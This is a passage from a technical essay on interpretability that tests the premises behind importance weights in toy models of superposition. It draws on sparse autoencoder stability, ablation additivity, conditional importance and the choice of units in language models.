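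The defence works better against disagreement between seeds than between sizes. SAEs of the same size could all learn "blue square" and agree perfectly. Whether a latent reappears also depends on the training method. SAEs trained with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents at a similar sparsity, though they reconstructed the activations less well. Still, when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed, so stable latents seem to reflect something the network learned.

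Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a definitive set of units exists. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, calls features and superposition a "pragmatically useful theory" that has had little testing, and says it is plausible that some features occupy several dimensions. The error on such a feature would have a direction as well as a size, so a single multiplier might not capture how much that error matters to the loss.

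### One term per feature

One way to choose between rival dictionaries is to test which one's units have additive effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active latents on each prompt and removed them in hundreds of random combinations. They then fitted a model in which each latent contributes a fixed amount to the behaviour under test, and measured how much of the variation the model did not explain on new combinations.

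The additive model missed some of the variation in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though often not much. Ma and colleagues compared the latents with rotated versions that spanned the same subspace and had the same total. The latents were closer to additive in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the typical share of variation missed was 2% for the latents and 12% for the rotated versions. This is good evidence that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions, though it doesn't show that they are the best ones.

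Even when latents' effects on a score add up exactly, their effects on the loss may not. Suppose the log odds of the correct word are zero without two latents, and each latent adds 2. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.109 nats. Removing both raises it by 0.675 nats, about three times the sum of the two separate increases.

Larger departures from additivity also occur in practice. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing eleven attention heads together changed the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by summing the effects of removing each head alone. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. When Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B in various combinations, the additive model failed to explain 64% of the variation in the response.

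None of this refutes the premise outright, because removal effects do not add up in the toy model either. In the two-feature network, removing both features raises the loss slightly more than the two separate removals combined, since each separate removal also ends some interference. The toy loss is a sum over the errors that remain after an edit, which we can calculate because every feature has its own output. A language model has no such outputs, so it is not obvious where to measure the errors.

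A more modest repair adds a term for each pair of features. In Ma and colleagues' 18 main settings, pair terms raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996. With the steering directions, pair terms cut the unexplained share from 64% to 39%. But importance would then be a table with an entry for every pair, like the cross terms in the curvature formula, and a feature's own weight would be only one entry in that table.

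### A squared error

The main reason to expect squared errors is that almost any smooth loss is quadratic near its minimum. Elhage and colleagues also give the errors a clear meaning by treating the toy network's inputs as the activations of a much larger imagined network with one neuron for each feature. The error on a feature is then the difference between its neuron's value and the value the smaller network recovers.

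The experiments on activation plateaus suggest keeping the multiplier but dropping the square. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a push $v$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|d_i\cdot v|^{q},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its sensitivity. The sensitivities play the same part as importance weights, and they seem to be far from equal. When the response was the KL divergence of the output, the most responsive direction that they tried was up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

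For likely feature directions, the fitted exponent $q$ was somewhat above 2, and the true value may be higher. In a toy network, replacing the exact features with directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them lowered $q$ from above 3 to between 2.3 and 2.6. The exponent affects how one large error compares with many small ones. With an exponent of 2 and equal weights, an error of 1 in one feature raises the loss as much as errors of 0.1 in 100 features. With an exponent of 3, it raises the loss as much as errors of 0.1 in 1,000 features. The toy loss would then exaggerate the harm from interference.

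Shi and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value. Suppose the layer only checks whether the feature exceeds 0.5. Reading 0.9 as 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.09 but leaves the layer's answer the same, while reading 0.55 as 0.45 makes the answer wrong with a squared error of only 0.01.

A squared error might still be a fair approximation on average if larger errors cross the threshold more often. The best-fitting multiplier would then depend on which errors the network tends to make, so two networks with different patterns of interference could need different multipliers for the same feature.

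### The same multiplier on every input

*Conditional importance* is an importance weight that varies with the context $c$, written $I_i(c)$ instead of $I_i$. For example, whether the subject of a sentence is plural matters a lot when the next word is a verb but hardly at all when it is a comma.

This need not make any difference. If the context is unrelated to the feature values, it is also unrelated to the network's errors, and the expected loss on feature $i$ is

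$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(c)\,(f_i-f_i')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[I_i(c)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-f_i')^2\big].$$

The best network is then the same as for a fixed weight equal to the average. Sharing a dimension still adds to the loss when two features never matter at the same time, because each disturbs the other whenever both are present, including when only one of them matters.

A network that can tell which context it is in has another option. Let a toy network have one dimension, and let feature A have a weight of 1 and be present on 30% of inputs. The subject is plural on 40% of inputs. This second feature has a weight of 1 when a verb is due, which happens on 10% of inputs, and 0 otherwise. If everything is independent and feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when present, the formulas for the two-feature network give:

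| What the network stores besides A | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0093 |
| "Plural subject", on every input | 0.0220 |
| "Plural subject", only when a verb is due | 0.0040 |

Storing the feature all the time is worse than dropping it, because it interferes with A when it has no use. The best of the three options is to store the combination "plural subject and a verb is due". This combination is a valid feature, and a constant weight of 1 describes it correctly.

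A defender of fixed weights can always split the features until each one matters equally wherever it is present, but it is hard to know when to stop. A feature may matter only before a verb, and then perhaps only in formal writing, and each distinction makes the list longer and the features narrower. If every input eventually becomes its own feature, the weights will be constant for any network, so we learn nothing from their being constant.

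*PolySAE* (2026) keeps the original list and instead lets each latent's contribution vary. It adds terms for pairs and triples of latents, so what a latent adds to the activation depends on which others are active. For GPT-2 small, this takes only about 3% more parameters than an ordinary SAE. The method describes activations, not the loss, but it shows that allowing for context does not require a separate latent for every combination.

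Experiments so far suggest that importance varies a lot in language models. Shafran and Geva, for example, found that the output is most sensitive to different directions in different contexts.

### Importance set by the task alone

In the dog breed example, the task makes floppy ears useful regardless of which network is trained on it. We can even define a number for a feature's usefulness from the data alone: the increase in the best possible next-token predictor's loss when it is denied access to that feature. But this number is the feature's total benefit, not a multiplier on its error, and it depends on which other features the predictor can still use. If two features carry the same information, each scores zero because the predictor can still use the other.

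Measurements on a trained network are another matter, because they depend on what the later layers have learned to read. Suppose that the later layers add $r f$ to the logit of one token, where $f$ is the feature's value and $P$ is the token's probability. The feature's curvature weight is then

$$C = \tfrac12\,r^2 P(1-P).$$

The task does not determine $r$. Early in training, $r$ and the curvature weight may both be close to zero, even though the feature is already as useful for the task as it will ever be. If the later layers come to rely on a second copy of the same information, $r$ may stay small permanently. Ablation effects, gradients, and the outputs used to train end-to-end dictionaries and masks all pass through the same later layers. Capacity depends only on the directions, but training shaped those directions with gradients that came back through the later layers. The eleven attention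 heads are a larger-scale example. Removing the three main heads alone changed the model's preference by only 0.28, because the network had also learned backups.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of binary inputs to report two unrelated features, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Although the task treated the features equally and the networks learned both perfectly, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

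Judging importance by the size of activations would therefore have ranked these features by difficulty and order of learning. Measures based on the loss should do better here, because completely removing either feature would reduce its output to guessing and raise the loss by the same amount.

The premise is only that the task determines a number, which could be true even if no single network can be used to find it. One could look for the number by training several networks on the same task and checking whether a feature gets similar values in each. McCann found moderate agreement between small bracket-tracking networks, which is the closest result so far. That agreement is consistent with a common cause in the task, but one network would give a poor estimate of the number.

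### The problem of units

Even if all five premises held, we could not compare two features' weights without first choosing units for their values. Like a curvature weight, an importance weight falls to a quarter if we change units so that the feature's values double, though the network is unchanged. Ablation effects do not depend on units, because rescaling a latent leaves its contribution the same. Li used rescaled copies of SAEs to check the ablation test on vision encoders, since removing a latent and removing its copy must have the same effect.

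Toy models give all their features the same range of values, and the choice of range is arbitrary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses values from 0 to 2 instead of the original 0 to 1, so its equal weights of 1 correspond to weights of 4 on the original scale. This is harmless when all the features share one range, but features in a language model have different ranges.

Suppose that feature A is present on 10% of tokens, with a largest value of 10 and a mean square of 5 when present. Feature B is present on 1% of tokens, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With directions of length 1, let their weights be 0.02 and 0.5 nats per squared unit. Other choices of unit reverse the ranking, and then reverse it again:

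| Choice of unit | Weight of A | Weight of B | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction has length 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | B |
| Largest value is 1 | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean square when present is 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | B |
| Mean square over all tokens is 1 | 0.01 | 0.0017 | A |

More activation data would not help to choose a scale, because activations can identify feature directions only up to order, sign and scale, as Shi and colleagues note. Setting a feature's mean square when present to 1 is closest to the toy models, since it puts features of different sizes on a common scale and leaves frequency out. The last choice in the table builds frequency into the weight, so it is no use to anyone who wants to keep frequency and weight separate.

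One could also choose each feature's unit so that every weight is exactly 1. The more important features would then have larger values, so the differences in importance would remain. For a network that can freely rescale the features it writes and reads, the problem is the same in either set of units.

### Three readings of the weight

The importance weight is most naturally read as standing in for an effect that arises by itself in real tasks, where some features improve the predictions more than others. Elhage and colleagues suggest this when they compare the benefit of representing a feature in the toy model to its potential to improve a real network's predictions. The premises don't have to hold exactly for this reading to work, since an average over contexts and a roughly quadratic loss would be enough once one had chosen a unit.

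This reading can also be tested. One could estimate each feature's importance weight and frequency in a large network, then use them to predict which features a smaller network trained on the same text will fail to represent. The reading would be less plausible if the weights did not improve on predictions from frequency alone, or if estimates of the same feature's weight differed widely between equally good networks.

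The weight could also be read as redundant once we know how often each feature occurs. Researchers can study a good deal of superposition in toy models with equal weights, such as that of Guo and colleagues, but these models are not evidence that the features of a language model are equally important.

Evidence against redundancy would be two feature sets that are equally frequent and equally strong but differ in their effect on the loss. Hoang and colleagues report something close to this on tasks where the model must pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. In one case, removing nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. But they had chosen the first nine for their role in such tasks, and a latent vital to a narrow task may contribute little to the loss on ordinary text.

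Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents and measured the loss on ordinary text. Their stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the two groups' total activity roughly equal. If only frequency mattered, removing the unstable group should have raised the loss more, since that group was active about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing the stable latents raised it far more. I take this as the better evidence that frequency is not enough, although the match in activity was only approximate.

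A defender of redundancy could answer that an unusually important latent combines several features of ordinary importance. That may be true, but no measurement could count against the idea unless there is a limit on how finely a latent can be divided.

On the third reading, the weight is a modelling device with no single counterpart in a real network. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. In the toy loss, one number determines how much a feature is worth storing, how much disturbing it raises the loss, and how much removing it raises the loss. In a language model these three quantities can differ, as they do for a feature that makes a prediction almost certain. On this reading, such a feature has no single importance, although each of the three quantities has a definite value.

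This reading would be hard to defend if measures built on different principles agreed. Suppose that rescaled ablation effects, curvature weights and the results of retraining without a feature all matched, up to one overall factor, across many features and several networks. The simplest explanation would be that they all estimate the same quantity. Most published comparisons are much weaker tests, because they compare an approximation with the effect it was designed to approximate, such as a gradient estimate with the effect of ablating the same latent.
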